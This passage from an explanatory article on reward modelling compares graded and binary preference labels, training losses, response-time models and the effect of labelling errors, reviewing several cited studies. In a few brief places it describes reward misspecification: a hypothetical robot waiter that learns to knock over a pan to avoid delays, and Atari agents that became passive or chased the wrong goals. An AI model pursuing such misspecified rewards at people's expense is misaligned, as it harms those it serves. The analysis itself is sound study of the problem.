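These tasks mostly have correct answers, and each worker used only one format. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had the same people use both formats on chatbot replies. Two annotators judged each of 720 items, which contained a conversation and two possible replies. The 33 annotators were students on a graduate computer science course. In one format they rated each reply from 1 to 5. In the other they said which reply was better, if either, and whether it was a little or much better. They used the two formats at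 different times, with the items in a new order.

| Agreement between two annotators | Separate ratings | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa for the full grade | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Weighted kappa for which reply was better | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Same verdict (A, B or neither) | 54% | 59% |

Dsouza and Kovatchev find no evidence here that comparisons are more reliable. The two figures in the first row measure different things, the quality of a single reply and the difference in quality between two. The second row is the fairer test, and its two figures are almost equal. With Shah and colleagues' circles, by contrast, comparing cut errors by almost two-thirds. Two circles side by side are easy to compare by eye, while two chatbot replies have to be read one after the other in either format. Video clips of robots could resemble either case, depending on whether the difference is visible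 at a glance.

The same annotator's ratings and direct comparison agreed only 60% of the time, with a kappa of 0.50. In most of the other cases one of the two verdicts was "neither", and the verdicts were opposite on about 12% of items. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the two formats may measure different things. They may be right, but they didn't ask anyone the same question twice in the same format. In the memory study described earlier, people repeated only 68% of their own comparisons after three days, so ordinary inconsistency could explain much of the mismatch.

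Annotators also disagreed about different items in the two formats. The correlation between the size of their disagreement on an item in one format and in the other was only 0.2. But each item had just two annotators, so a large disagreement can easily be due to chance, and chance disagreements wouldn't recur in the other format. The finding is therefore weak evidence that the format makes particular items hard.

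### Goals that a ranking can't settle

The case for graded answers has so far been about efficiency. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) makes the stronger claim that some goals cannot be reached no matter how many rankings people provide.

The proof uses two language models that differ on two prompts. Model 1 answers the first prompt better, and model 2 answers the second better. Two developers agree on which answers are better, but one cares more about the first prompt and so prefers model 1, while the other cares more about the second and prefers model 2. Their comparisons are identical, so any training method that relies on them will choose the same model for both developers, and one will get the model they like less.

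Binary choices can favor the worse model because they don't record how much better one response is than another. Suppose model A avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, worth 100 points, and model B has slightly better style on two other prompts, worth 0.2 points each. B wins two of the three comparisons, but A is better by 99.6 points in total.

The Bradley–Terry model uses choice rates to estimate how much better one option is than another. Whitfill and Slocum make a good argument that choice rates instead show how easily people can tell which option is better. Nearly everyone will prefer a text without an obvious spelling mistake to the same text with it, and nearly everyone will prefer safe medical advice to dangerous advice. The choice rates are almost the same, but the stakes are much higher for the medical advice. The same problem could arise with the robot waiter, because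 people would almost always reject a trajectory that obviously wastes a few seconds, just as they would reject one that knocks over a hot pan.

However, the theorem covers only comparisons between two answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't show that rankings in general are insufficient. A developer could also ask, "Would you rather fix the medical error or the two style problems?" The answer is a binary choice, and it settles the example by showing which improvement the person values more. Whitfill and Slocum mention choices between lotteries as another way to measure how much people value an improvement. Comparisons of robot trajectories often include such trade-offs already, because one trajectory may be faster while the other keeps clear of the pan. As the two-feature example showed, enough of these comparisons determine the relative weights without a slider.

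### Willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum ask people to express strength of preference in money. The labeller picks the better answer and states the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. The appeal of money is that $5 is worth five times as much as $1, whereas nobody knows whether a rating of 5 means five times as much as a rating of 1. The payments were hypothetical, but Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research that found stated and real payments broadly similar.

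The CardinalPrefs data set contains more than 25,000 of these judgements from five labellers, who reported that naming an amount took 6–10% longer than choosing alone. In one test on held-out data, a model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices. This shows that the amounts contain a learnable pattern, though a model trained on amounts would be expected to predict them better.

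Another argument against the Bradley–Terry model doesn't work. The argument is that the model implies a logistic distribution for how strongly people prefer one option to the other, whereas the measured distribution is more sharply peaked. But the logistic curve describes the errors around the gap between the two options in a single pair. The distribution of gaps across thousands of different pairs depends on which pairs the researchers collected.

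Their best evidence comes from a small experiment in which labellers could judge the final outcome. Labellers saw two imaginary models that differed on only three prompts. They compared the answers, named amounts for the differences, and then said which model they preferred overall. A method that used the amounts selected the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for a method that used only the choices. The methods disagreed in 48 cases. Only the amounts led to the preferred model in 32 of these, and only the choices did in 4. In the other 12, the labeller was indifferent, so either model was acceptable.

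We would expect this result if the amounts reflected how much people cared. The two methods agreed in 88% of cases, so binary choices are often enough. One reason for caution is that Whitfill and Slocum piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded the one with promising results.

In an experiment with simulated labels, one language model was given the exact difference in reward between pairs of answers, and another was given only the direction of that difference. The first model reached a 50% higher average reward, which is the gain available if labels are free of error.

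With the real labels, the gain was smaller and less certain. The model trained on amounts favoured the better answer in 51.6% of held-out pairs, and the model trained on choices did so in 51.1%, so neither did much better than chance. When pairs were weighted by the stated amounts, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. The model trained on choices did better on differences of style (66.7% against 55.6%), which fits the idea that training on choices leads a model to learn more about differences people care less about. On Arena-Hard, a test that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, the win rate was 5.9% with amounts and 3.8% with choices.

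Whitfill and Slocum don't report margins of error for these figures, and the results changed a lot with the training setting that controls how closely the model must stay to its starting point. At a looser setting, the share of correctly ranked pairs was 65% with amounts and 50% with choices. At a stricter one, it was 34% for both, which is worse than guessing. Amounts did at least as well as choices on the weighted measures at every setting, but these results don't reliably show how large the advantage is.

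### When people stretch the scale

The main objection to graded answers is that people use scales differently, and one person's use of a scale can change over time. Shah and colleagues give both among their reasons for preferring comparisons. This kind of distortion doesn't affect a binary choice. Someone who halves every slider position still marks the same clip as better, but an analyst who takes the positions literally will conclude that every gap is half as large.

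Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts to correct for differences between people. This works if labellers see similar pairs. Suppose one labeller judges medical advice and gives amounts of $1, $10 and $40, while another judges small talk and gives $0.10, $1 and $4. After the division, the two sets of labels are identical, so a dangerous error counts no more than a dull reply. Assigning pairs at random would largely prevent this. Having everyone judge a small set of the same pairs would also help, because it would show how differently people value the same improvement. In CardinalPrefs, each training pair has an amount from only one labeller. On a separate small set judged by several labellers, they agreed about 67% of the time.

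Wilde and colleagues' method avoids part of the problem by estimating a saturation gap for each person, but it assumes that this gap stays fixed. Suppose somebody starts with a saturation gap of 5 and puts the slider at 0.6 for a reward gap of 3. Later they see a robot drop a drink on the customer and decide to save the end of the slider for disasters. If their saturation gap doubles to 10, they will now give the same pair 0.3. An analyst who assumes nothing has changed will read the second answer as a reward gap of 1.5.

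Drift in how a person uses the slider would average out if old and new clips were mixed at random, but not when people label clips while the agent is still learning, because the later clips come from a better agent. If the person moves the slider less far as the session goes on, that could mean that the agent's attempts have become more alike, or that the person has become harder to impress. Researchers could tell which by showing a few early pairs again near the end.

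Choices have a milder version of the same problem. Choice rates give the size of a gap only for a given β, and β can fall when people get tired or bored. The estimated gaps then shrink, just as they do when someone moves the slider less. But the analyst can still use the order of the clips, which a change in β doesn't reverse, and can get an order from a slider too by keeping only the side on which it landed. Wilde and colleagues didn't test whether that side is as reliable as a direct choice. Shah and colleagues had people score items one at a time, so they didn't measure this either.

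## How can strength of preference be used in training?

A strength rating affects the reward model only if the training loss uses it. With a binary choice, the target probability for the preferred clip is 1, so the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two clips' predicted rewards grows, even if the preference was slight.

A soft label replaces the preferred clip's usual label of 1 with a smaller number, such as 0.7. The loss is then lowest when the model gives that clip a 70% chance of winning. With β = 1, this corresponds to a reward gap of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Training moves the gap toward that value, whether it starts above or below it.

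### Where the 0.7 comes from

If seven out of ten people choose clip A, 0.7 estimates the choice probability the Bradley–Terry model is meant to predict. Training on 0.7 as a single soft label gives the same fit as training on the ten choices separately, because the soft-label loss equals the average of the ten losses.

An analyst may convert one person's rating of option A as "slightly better" into a label of 0.7. This label is only a rescaled rating, and it can differ from the probability that people choose A. Suppose two robots do the same job equally well, but one finishes a second sooner. Everyone might choose the faster robot and call it slightly better. The probability of choosing it is then close to 1, while the label is still 0.7.

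The number the analyst chooses also determines the size of the gap. Coding "slightly better" as 0.6 implies a gap of 0.41, and coding it as 0.75 implies a gap of 1.10, 2.7 times as large.

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, suggest telling labellers that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the answer. The rating then becomes an estimate of what share of people would prefer that answer, so a labeller who dislikes a popular answer must report what other people would choose instead of their own preference.

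### Three losses on one pair

Suppose a labeller rates one answer "much better" than another, which counts as 3 on a scale where "slightly better" is 1 and "better" is 2. The reward model already puts the preferred answer ahead by 3. Three losses treat this pair differently (σ is the logistic function, and the last column shows how strongly training pushes the gap upwards):

| Loss | Formula | Value | Push on the gap |
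|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | −log σ(3) | 0.049 | 0.05 |
| With a margin | −log σ(3 − 3) | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Scaled by strength | −3 log σ(3) | 0.146 | 0.14 |

The ordinary loss does not use the rating. The margin loss subtracts the rating from the fitted gap in reward, which assumes that ratings and rewards share a unit. With a margin of 3, a gap of 3 gets the same penalty as a gap of 0 under the ordinary loss. If the ratings were recorded as 10, 20 and 30 instead of 1, 2 and 3, the gaps would have to be ten times as large to meet the margins.

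The scaled loss counts a "much better" pair three times and a "slightly better" pair once. This assumes that the "much better" pair deserves three times the weight, but not that its reward gap should be three times as large. Recording the grades as 10, 20 and 30 instead of 1, 2 and 3 would multiply every penalty by ten and leave the best fit unchanged.

The margin and scaled losses can rank the same two answers differently. Suppose seven people rate A slightly better and three rate B much better. The ordinary loss gives A a reward 0.85 higher than B's. The scaled loss puts B ahead by 0.25, because it weights each slight preference by 1 and each strong one by 3, for totals of 7 and 9. The margin loss puts A ahead by 1.3. However large a label's margin, its gradient with respect to the reward difference is at most 1 in size, so three strong preferences can't outweigh seven weak ones. The scaled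 loss is therefore the better choice for a designer who wants a minority's strong preferences to be able to outweigh a majority's weak ones.

### NVIDIA's comparison

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, compared the three losses at the chipmaker NVIDIA. They trained reward models on 6,766 pairs of chatbot answers and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which one answer counts as correct. The scores are percentages:

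| Starting point | Ordinary | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general language model | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| A model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

The model trained only on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, so only the scaled loss improved on it. The gains are small, and with 2,985 pairs, each score has a sampling error of at least half a point. Starting from the general model, the scaled loss did better than the ordinary loss on difficult chat questions (83.5 against 80.3) and on safety (93.2 against 90.5), but worse on reasoning (96.0 against 97.9).

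The advantage mostly disappeared when Wang and colleagues used the same three losses to train a language model without a separate reward model. On Arena-Hard, the resulting models scored 52.8 (ordinary), 52.6 (margin) and 52.9 (scaled), with margins of error of about 3 points.

The strength ratings were also much less noisy than one person's would be. Three to five people rated each pair, and the researchers averaged the three ratings closest to one another. They dropped the 10% of pairs on which those three differed by more than two points, and then the 22% of the remaining pairs whose average rounded to zero. Weighted kappa rose from 0.49 to 0.88, but keeping the most similar ratings is bound to raise agreement, whether or not it makes the ratings more accurate.

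*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger NVIDIA data set of 40,476 pairs, which used the same scale and a similar cleaning procedure. Ratings of general, scientific and coding answers clustered around "better" in one direction or the other, while ratings of answers in languages other than English clustered around zero. A scaled loss would therefore give the average multilingual pair less weight. The researchers suggest that the company supplying the multilingual raters may have trained them differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. Neither explanation is enough by itself, because the 2024 ratings clustered around zero even though they came from the same supplier and the same prompt collection as the coding ratings.

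### When finer grades help

Liu and colleagues prove that graded labels have a statistical advantage over binary ones if the graded labels are unbiased, meaning that the average label for each pair equals the share of the population that prefers A.

Suppose binary labels are 1, meaning A wins, in 80% of cases and 0 in the rest. If labellers can also record a tie, worth 0.5, they might record A as the winner 60% of the time and a tie 40% of the time. The average is 0.8 either way, but the variance falls from 0.16 to 0.06. Settling each tie with a coin toss would turn the graded labels back into binary ones, so the binary labels are equivalent to the graded labels with the noise of the coin tosses added.

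The theorem concerns Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of models can fit random plus and minus signs. If both kinds of label are unbiased, graded labels never give a higher complexity than binary labels. A lower complexity gives a tighter limit on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular model will be more accurate. Five grades aren't always better than three, because the comparison between two graded scales holds only if adding noise to the finer labels would produce the coarser ones.

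Liu and colleagues used an existing reward model to generate labels that met this condition exactly. A small Llama model scored 76.7% on RewardBench with binary labels, 80.2% with three grades and 81.0% with five. A small Gemma model improved from 82.4% with binary labels to 85.8% with either graded scale. On pairs like those in the training data, five grades improved accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

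People may not meet the condition. If everyone slightly prefers the faster robot, the average label is 0.75 under the suggested coding, but the share who prefer it is 100%. Labellers who cautiously avoid the ends of the scale also bias the average. If this changes an average of 0.9 to 0.7, the fitted gap falls from 2.2 to 0.85, and collecting more labels won't correct the error.

Liu and colleagues compare labellers to the crowd in an English weight-judging competition that the statistician Francis Galton described in 1907. The crowd's 787 guesses of an ox's weight averaged 1,197 pounds, one pound below the truth. But labellers who choose "slightly better" have no shared unit of measurement, as the crowd did with pounds.

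### Grades inside the reward model

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) puts the grades in the reward model's output instead of in the labels. For each answer, the model assigns a probability to every rating on a fixed scale. The probability that answer A beats answer B is then the probability that a rating drawn from A's distribution is higher than one drawn from B's.

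Suppose the scale runs from 1 to 3, and the model gives ratings of 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50% for A and 50%, 30% and 20% for B. A's rating is then higher than B's 55% of the time, lower 16% of the time and equal 29% of the time. When a labeller chose A, training raises the probability that A's rating is higher.

This model can show uncertainty about a single answer, such as an even split between the top and bottom ratings, but it doesn't learn strength of preference from ordinary choices. When the labels agree, training pushes the winner towards the top rating and the loser towards the bottom, even if people barely preferred the winner. To give the ratings a fixed meaning, the researchers added labels marking each answer as good, normal or bad.

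Without these extra labels, the models averaged between 64.6% and 68.5% on three benchmarks, depending on their size. The labels added 0.3 to 1.0 points. When the average included RewardBench, which the researchers exclude because of contamination, the labels lowered the score for three of the four model sizes. DeepSeek's Bradley–Terry model with 27 billion parameters scored 64.3%, while a model with 14 billion parameters trained with the new method scored 67.0%. The two models may differ in more than the method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

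### Choice and response time together

The time someone takes to choose indicates the strength of their preference without requiring an extra question. In the drift-diffusion model, a standard model of quick decisions in psychology, a person gathers noisy evidence until the running total reaches one of two boundaries, choosing A at $+a$ and B at $-a$. The total drifts at an average rate equal to the reward gap $g$. When the gap is small, the total wanders for longer before it reaches a boundary, so people take longer to choose between options with similar rewards.

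The model gives formulas for the choice probability and the mean time:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2ag}} \qquad\qquad \text{mean time} = \frac{a \tanh(ag)}{g}$$

The first is the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 2a. A cautious person has a higher boundary, so they choose more slowly and more consistently.

Choice and time together give the gap directly. Let $Y$ be 1 if the person chooses A and −1 if they choose B. When they decide, the total is $aY$. Since evidence arrives at rate $g$ and the noise averages out, the average total is also $g$ times the mean time $T$. Setting the two equal gives

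$$g = a \times \frac{\text{mean of } Y}{\text{mean of } T}$$

With $a = 1$, for example, an average choice of 0.964 and a mean time of 0.482 give a gap of 2.

How much the time adds depends heavily on the gap. Fisher information, introduced in the previous section, puts a number on it:

| Reward gap (a = 1) | Better clip chosen | Mean time | Untimed choices that one timed choice is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
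| 0.2 | 60% | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| 0.4 | 69% | 0.95 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 | 186 |

Response time is almost no help in estimating the reward gap between two options when that gap is small. The mean time hardly changes between a gap of 0.2 and a gap of 0.4, while the choice rate changes by nine percentage points. When the gap is large, people nearly always make the same choice, but their response time still shows how large it is.

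These figures depend on the analyst knowing $a$ and separating decision time from the time the person spends on everything else. Adding half a unit of reading time to the mean of 0.482 above would lower the estimated gap from 2 to 0.98.

### Estimating with one time per pair

In practice, each pair usually has one choice and one time, so there are no averages to divide. The analyst needs a second model that predicts the mean time for each pair, and its errors carry over to the reward. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, designed a loss that is less sensitive to them. They first estimate a rough gap $\hat g$ and a mean time $\hat t$ for each pair, and then choose the gap $g$ that minimises the average of

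$$\big[\,Y - (T - \hat t\,)\,\hat g - g\,\hat t\;\big]^2$$

The middle term corrects for the error in the predicted time $\hat t$. Suppose the true gap is 2 and the predicted time is 10% too high. Dividing the average choice by the predicted time gives 1.82, which is 9% too low. With a rough gap of 1.8, which is 10% too low, the corrected loss gives 1.98. The remaining error is only about 1% because the errors in the predicted time and the rough gap are multiplied together.

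Sawarni and colleagues tested the corrected loss on linear rewards, on rewards from random neural networks, and on images from a text-to-image data set with about 500,000 entries. They compared it with the ordinary loss on choices alone and with a loss that used response times without the correction. The corrected loss estimated the reward more accurately in all three settings, and its advantage over the loss on choices alone grew as rewards became larger. But the researchers simulated every response time from the drift-diffusion model, including those for the images. The experiments therefore show that the corrected loss works when people decide as the model assumes, but they don't test whether people decide that way.

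Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, used real response times from an experiment in which people chose between payments at different dates. They fitted a drift-diffusion model to 100 choices and response times from each person, then predicted 40 of that person's other choices. The average error rate was 6%, lower than for a model fitted to choices alone. People also appeared more patient when response times were included.

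The times themselves were harder to predict. Echenique and colleagues call the predictions quite accurate because 95% of the observed times fell within one standard deviation of the predicted mean. In a normal distribution only about 68% would, so the model may have predicted too wide a spread.

### Ranking times within groups

Comparing two long chatbot answers takes much more reading than choosing between two payments, so response times depend more on the length of the answers and the person's reading speed. Interruptions also affect them. *ResponseRank* handles these problems by comparing times only within groups, such as comparisons of similar length judged by the same person. It uses only the order of the times, so a ten-minute interruption can do no more than make a comparison the slowest in its group.

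The method ranks a group of comparisons from fastest to slowest and adds an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero at the bottom. It then adjusts the rewards to make this ranking likely. To calculate that likelihood, it fills the ranking one place at a time from the top, and each remaining comparison's chance of coming next is proportional to $e$ raised to its predicted gap.

Suppose a group has two comparisons, and the reward model predicts the right winner in both. If the predicted reward gap is 2 for the faster choice and 1 for the slower one, the probability of the observed ranking is 49%. If the gaps are swapped, it is 22%, so training favours the first set of rewards. The ordinary loss is the same in both cases. With only one comparison in the group, the method reduces to the Bradley–Terry loss.

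In simulations where each group had its own response speed, ResponseRank matched the Bradley–Terry model with 61% to 83% of the data. Shuffling the response times made ResponseRank perform worse, so the times contributed. A method that treated response times as direct measures of preference strength did worse than using choices alone.

Real response times didn't help when the researchers tested them on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowd workers compared chatbot answers, with four people judging each pair. The researchers ranked comparisons by response time, by the strength that workers stated ("slight" or "clear"), or by how many of the four agreed. On RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, ranking by agreement improved accuracy by 3.0 points over the Bradley–Terry model. Ranking by stated strength improved it by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Response times may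 have been uninformative because the workers also had to rate strength and write justifications, which could have obscured how long they took to decide.

Ranking by agreement matched the Bradley–Terry model's final RewardBench 2 score with about 30% fewer pairs. This may not save labour, because several people must judge each pair to measure agreement.

Another test used trajectories from three simulated robots and a driving task, with 5,000 comparisons per task. The strength of each preference came from the true difference in return between the two trajectories instead of from a person. The resulting behaviour generally improved, but the differences were often within the margin of error of five runs.

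### Patients as trajectories

*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas. It represents 25,370 intensive care stays as trajectories of up to 72 hours. The states are measurements such as blood pressure, and the actions are doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure.

A language model read each patient's discharge summary and graded the course of the illness from 1 to 5. Patients who died received a 1 or 2, and survivors received a 3 to 5, with higher grades for better recoveries. On 150 summaries, the model agreed with clinicians about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another (weighted kappa of 0.91 against 0.92).

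The researchers then paired patients whose grades differed by at least a set minimum. Their loss combines a margin with scaling, and both increase with the difference in grade. The scaling weight is that difference multiplied by two scores between 0 and 1 for how much each summary reveals about sepsis treatment. If those scores are 0.9 and 0.8, a pair graded 5 and 2 gets a weight of 3 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 2.16. A pair graded 5 and 4 with the same scores would get 0.72, if the minimum allowed it.

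The learned reward had a rank correlation of 0.48 with days free of organ support, compared with 0.38 for a reward based only on survival. The survival reward naturally correlated more strongly with mortality (−0.64 against −0.57). Patients tended to recover faster when doctors' decisions were closer to the learned policy, though Tan and colleagues stress that this association doesn't prove the policy would help. Removing the relevance scores lowered the correlation with organ-support-free days to 0.44, but that comparison doesn't show how much the weighting by grade contributed.

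The weighting assumes that all steps between grades matter equally. Grades 1 and 2 both describe deaths, and grade 3 describes survival with severe complications, but the step from 2 to 3 gets the same weight and margin as the step from 1 to 2. A language model can grade summaries consistently even if the differences between its grades are not proportional to the differences in reward.

### What is lost with the subtle pairs

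Discarding close pairs is common because their labels are weak evidence of which item is better, and people often change those labels when asked again. Liu and colleagues report that Llama 3's developers collected four grades of preference, treated the top two as equivalent, and discarded pairs graded "slightly better" or "marginally better".

But near-ties also show which differences people don't care about. If labellers are split between a fast robot and a careful one, the reward model should learn that the extra speed roughly makes up for the lost care. Without such pairs, it trains only on cases where one quality clearly outweighs the other.

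Dropping weak preferences can also exaggerate the reward gaps estimated from the remaining labels. Suppose 70 of 100 people prefer clip A, 40 of them clearly, and 30 prefer clip B, five of them clearly. All 100 labels imply a reward gap of 0.85, but the clear ones alone split 40 to 5, which implies a gap of 2.1.

One of Liu and colleagues' experiments suggests that including ties in the training data can make a model much less overconfident. They trained models on 32,768 simulated comparisons and varied the share of ties. Without ties, the Gemma model picked the right answer in 93.6% of pairs like those in its training data, but its average cross-entropy loss was 6.48, compared with 0.69 for giving each answer a 50% chance. The model usually ranked the answers correctly but was far too confident. When a quarter of the pairs were ties, the loss fell to 0.60 and accuracy was 94.7%. Accuracy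 on RewardBench didn't improve consistently as the share of ties rose, and training only on ties failed completely.

Soft labels can keep a pair of similar responses in the training data without treating either one as a clear winner. In NVIDIA's 2024 data, a pair was scored zero and dropped if two annotators called one response "slightly better" and a third said the same of the other. A soft label of two-thirds would have recorded which response won and that the vote was close.

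## What does random labelling error do to the estimated reward?

A contractor who thinks the left robot hopped better may accidentally press the key for the robot on the right. The Bradley–Terry model allows for wrong choices, but it treats them as rare when one clip is clearly better. Slips happen on obvious pairs too. The simplest model of them reverses the label with the same probability ε for every pair.

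A label can then favour clip A in two ways. The person prefers A, with probability $p$, and records it correctly, or they prefer B and slip. The rate at which the labels favour A is therefore

$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p$$

With ε = 0.1, the labels favour A at least 10% and at most 90% of the time. An analyst who doesn't allow for slips will convert $q$ into log-odds and read the result as the reward gap. With β = 1, this gives:

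| True gap | A preferred | Labels for A (10% slips) | Gap read, 5% slips | Gap read, 10% slips | Gap read, 20% slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55.0% | 54.0% | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 80.5% | 1.68 | 1.42 | 0.99 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 89.8% | 2.90 | 2.18 | 1.38 |
| No limit | 100% | 90.0% | 2.94 | 2.20 | 1.39 |

As long as ε is the same for every pair and below one half, a larger true gap still gives a larger estimate, but the estimates are too small. At an error rate of 10%, the gap of 0.2 shrinks by a fifth and the gap of 6 by almost two-thirds, and no estimated gap can exceed 2.20.

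Ordinary indecision is less harmful in this respect. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) distinguishes mislabelled data, in which labels flip at a fixed rate, from uncertain data, in which people respond less sharply to the reward gap. Halving β produces uncertain data. On the two closer pairs it causes more wrong labels than 10% slips do, but it changes only the unit of the reward, as the first section explained.

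### Sums and trade-offs

Uneven compression matters when an agent has to weigh one outcome against another. Suppose a robot waiter loses 6 points for knocking over a pan and 2 for each delay. Labellers compare only clips that differ by one knock or one delay, and 10% of their labels are flipped at random. The estimated penalties are then 2.18 points for a knock and 1.42 for a delay.

The true penalty is 6 points for knocking over the pan and 4 for two delays. The estimated penalties are 2.18 for the knock and 2.83 for two delays, so an agent trained on them would knock over the pan to avoid being delayed twice. It would also accept up to a 65% chance of a knock to avoid one delay, when the true penalties justify at most 33%.

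Direct comparisons of a knock with two delays would help. The true gap is 2, so about 80% of the labels would favour the two delays. No pair of penalties matches all three choice rates, so the fit is a compromise. With equal numbers of labels for each kind of comparison, the best-fitting penalties are about 2.9 for a knock and 0.88 for a delay. Both are still too small, but their ratio is 3.3, close to the true ratio of 3, so the agent leaves the pan alone.

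### The cost in labels

Close pairs need many labels even if labellers make no random errors. As the first section showed, 100 choices are too few to establish the direction of a reward gap of 0.2, because the expected estimate is only one standard error from zero. It takes about 400 choices to put it two standard errors away.

An analyst who knows ε can correct for the compression, but the corrected estimate is less precise, so more labels are needed to match the precision possible without slips. At a slip rate of 10%, it takes 1.6 times as many labels for a gap of 0.2, 2.3 times as many for a gap of 2, and 58 times as many for a gap of 6. The increase is so large for a gap of 6 because, without slips, the worse clip wins only about once in 400 comparisons, and the gap is estimated from how rare those wins are. With slips, the worse clip wins about once in ten comparisons, almost always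 because of a slip.

For nearly tied pairs, a slip rate of ε multiplies the number of labels needed by about 1/(1 − 2ε)². By this measure, 2,000 labels are as informative as 1,280 clean ones at a slip rate of 10%, 720 at 20%, 80 at 40% and 20 at 45%.

Finding out which clip is better takes fewer labels than measuring the gap, but there is a limit to how few. Suppose we know the size Δ of the gap but not its direction, and we want at most a probability α of getting the direction wrong. Xing proves that the number of labels $n$ must satisfy

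$$n \ge \frac{4(1-2\alpha)^2}{\beta^2 \Delta^2}$$

With a gap of 0.2 and a 5% chance of error, any method needs at least 81 labels at β = 1 and at least 324 at β = 0.5. The real requirement is higher than these bounds. A majority vote, the best possible rule here, needs about 270 labels at β = 1, as calculated in the first section.

On such a close pair, a slip rate of 10% has about the same effect as lowering β from 1 to 0.8, which raises the minimum number of labels from 81 to 127. A slip rate of 25% is about as bad as halving β. Xing interprets β as a measure of attention and concludes that a few careful comparisons can be more useful than many careless ones. The formula requires a quarter as many labels from someone who responds twice as sharply to a small gap.

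### Mistakes in Atari games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) ran an early test of how labelling mistakes affect a trained agent in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained agents on nine Atari video games, using recordings of expert play and up to 6,800 comparisons of 1.7-second clips. Their human labellers made mistakes on 5% to 10% of pairs. To measure the effect of such mistakes, the researchers had a simulated labeller, which otherwise followed the game score, make them at various rates. Rates of 5% to 10% did little harm in most games but considerable harm in Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game in which points are rare.

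Part of the tolerance was built in, because Ibarz and colleagues, like Christiano and colleagues, assumed that 10% of answers were random. This is equivalent to assuming a slip rate of 5%.

Montezuma's Revenge may be the exception because points are rare in it. In most pairs, neither clip contains any reward, so the correct label is a tie. Suppose that only 5% of 6,800 pairs contain a reward and that 10% of labels are wrong. The data then include 306 correct preferences and, if mistakes also turn ties into preferences, about 650 false ones. The false preferences favour either clip at random, so they would cancel out in a large enough data set, but 6,800 labels may be too few.

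Mistakes only partly explain why human labels did worse than simulated ones in this game. The labeller also marked down clips in which the character died, although the game score doesn't penalise death, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, labellers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. More careful labelling wouldn't have removed these differences between the labellers' preferences and the game score.

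### Simulated teachers and the 50% mark

In 2021, the B-Pref benchmark introduced a common set of simulated labellers, called teachers. One always picks the clip with the higher return, one reverses its answers at a fixed rate, and one calls a tie when the returns are close. Simulated teachers cost less than human labellers and make experiments repeatable, but the rules that generate their mistakes may not match how people make mistakes.

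Yang and colleagues used teachers of this kind in their 2026 tests with a simulated four-legged robot. With 2,000 labelled pairs, their method's performance declined gradually as noise rose to 20%, and at that level it still beat the competing methods. The drop mentioned earlier came near 50%. The gradual decline is roughly what the formula for close pairs suggests. At 20% slips, 2,000 labels are worth about 720 clean ones, and in a separate test, cutting the number of pairs from 2,000 to 200 lowered performance by only about 10%.

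At 50% noise, fewer than half of the original preferences were reversed, because the procedure replaced a preference with either its opposite or a tie, and a tie with a preference. If opposites and ties were equally likely, half of the original preferences would remain correct, a quarter would be reversed and a quarter would become ties. Correct preferences would still outnumber reversed ones by two to one, so the drop would have come while the labels still contained useful information, unlike labels that flip half the time.

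Im and Li's theory helps to explain why performance can hold up as the flip rate rises. They study preference optimisation, which trains a language model directly on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. They assume that prompts form two clusters, and that the first of two answers is right in one cluster and the second is right in the other. If the clusters are tight and far apart, and there are enough labels, the trained model makes almost no errors on new prompts until the flip rate gets close to one half. If the clusters are looser, the number of labels needed to tolerate a flip rate of ε grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², the same factor as for a close pair of clips.

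Their experiments show the same pattern. They trained versions of Llama, a language model, to recognise statements that express a particular attitude, and flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels. One attitude was willingness to make acausal trades, which are deals between agents that cannot communicate, and another was a desire to remove safety precautions. In the main 8-billion-parameter model, the average internal representations of matching and non-matching statements were 18.3 units apart for acausal trades and 5.1 for safety precautions. Accuracy stayed high at larger flip rates for acausal trades than for safety precautions.

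These results measure only whether the model picks the right answer, so a model could score perfectly and still shrink a reward gap of 6 to 2.18. The theorem also covers only early training, when a model is less likely to have memorised individual wrong labels.

### A third of the labels wrong

A much larger share of wrong labels can be tolerable if they fall mainly on close pairs. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They generated up to 300,000 comparisons of chatbot answers and trained smaller reward models on them. Each small model then chose the best of up to 8,192 answers to new prompts, and the large model scored its choices.

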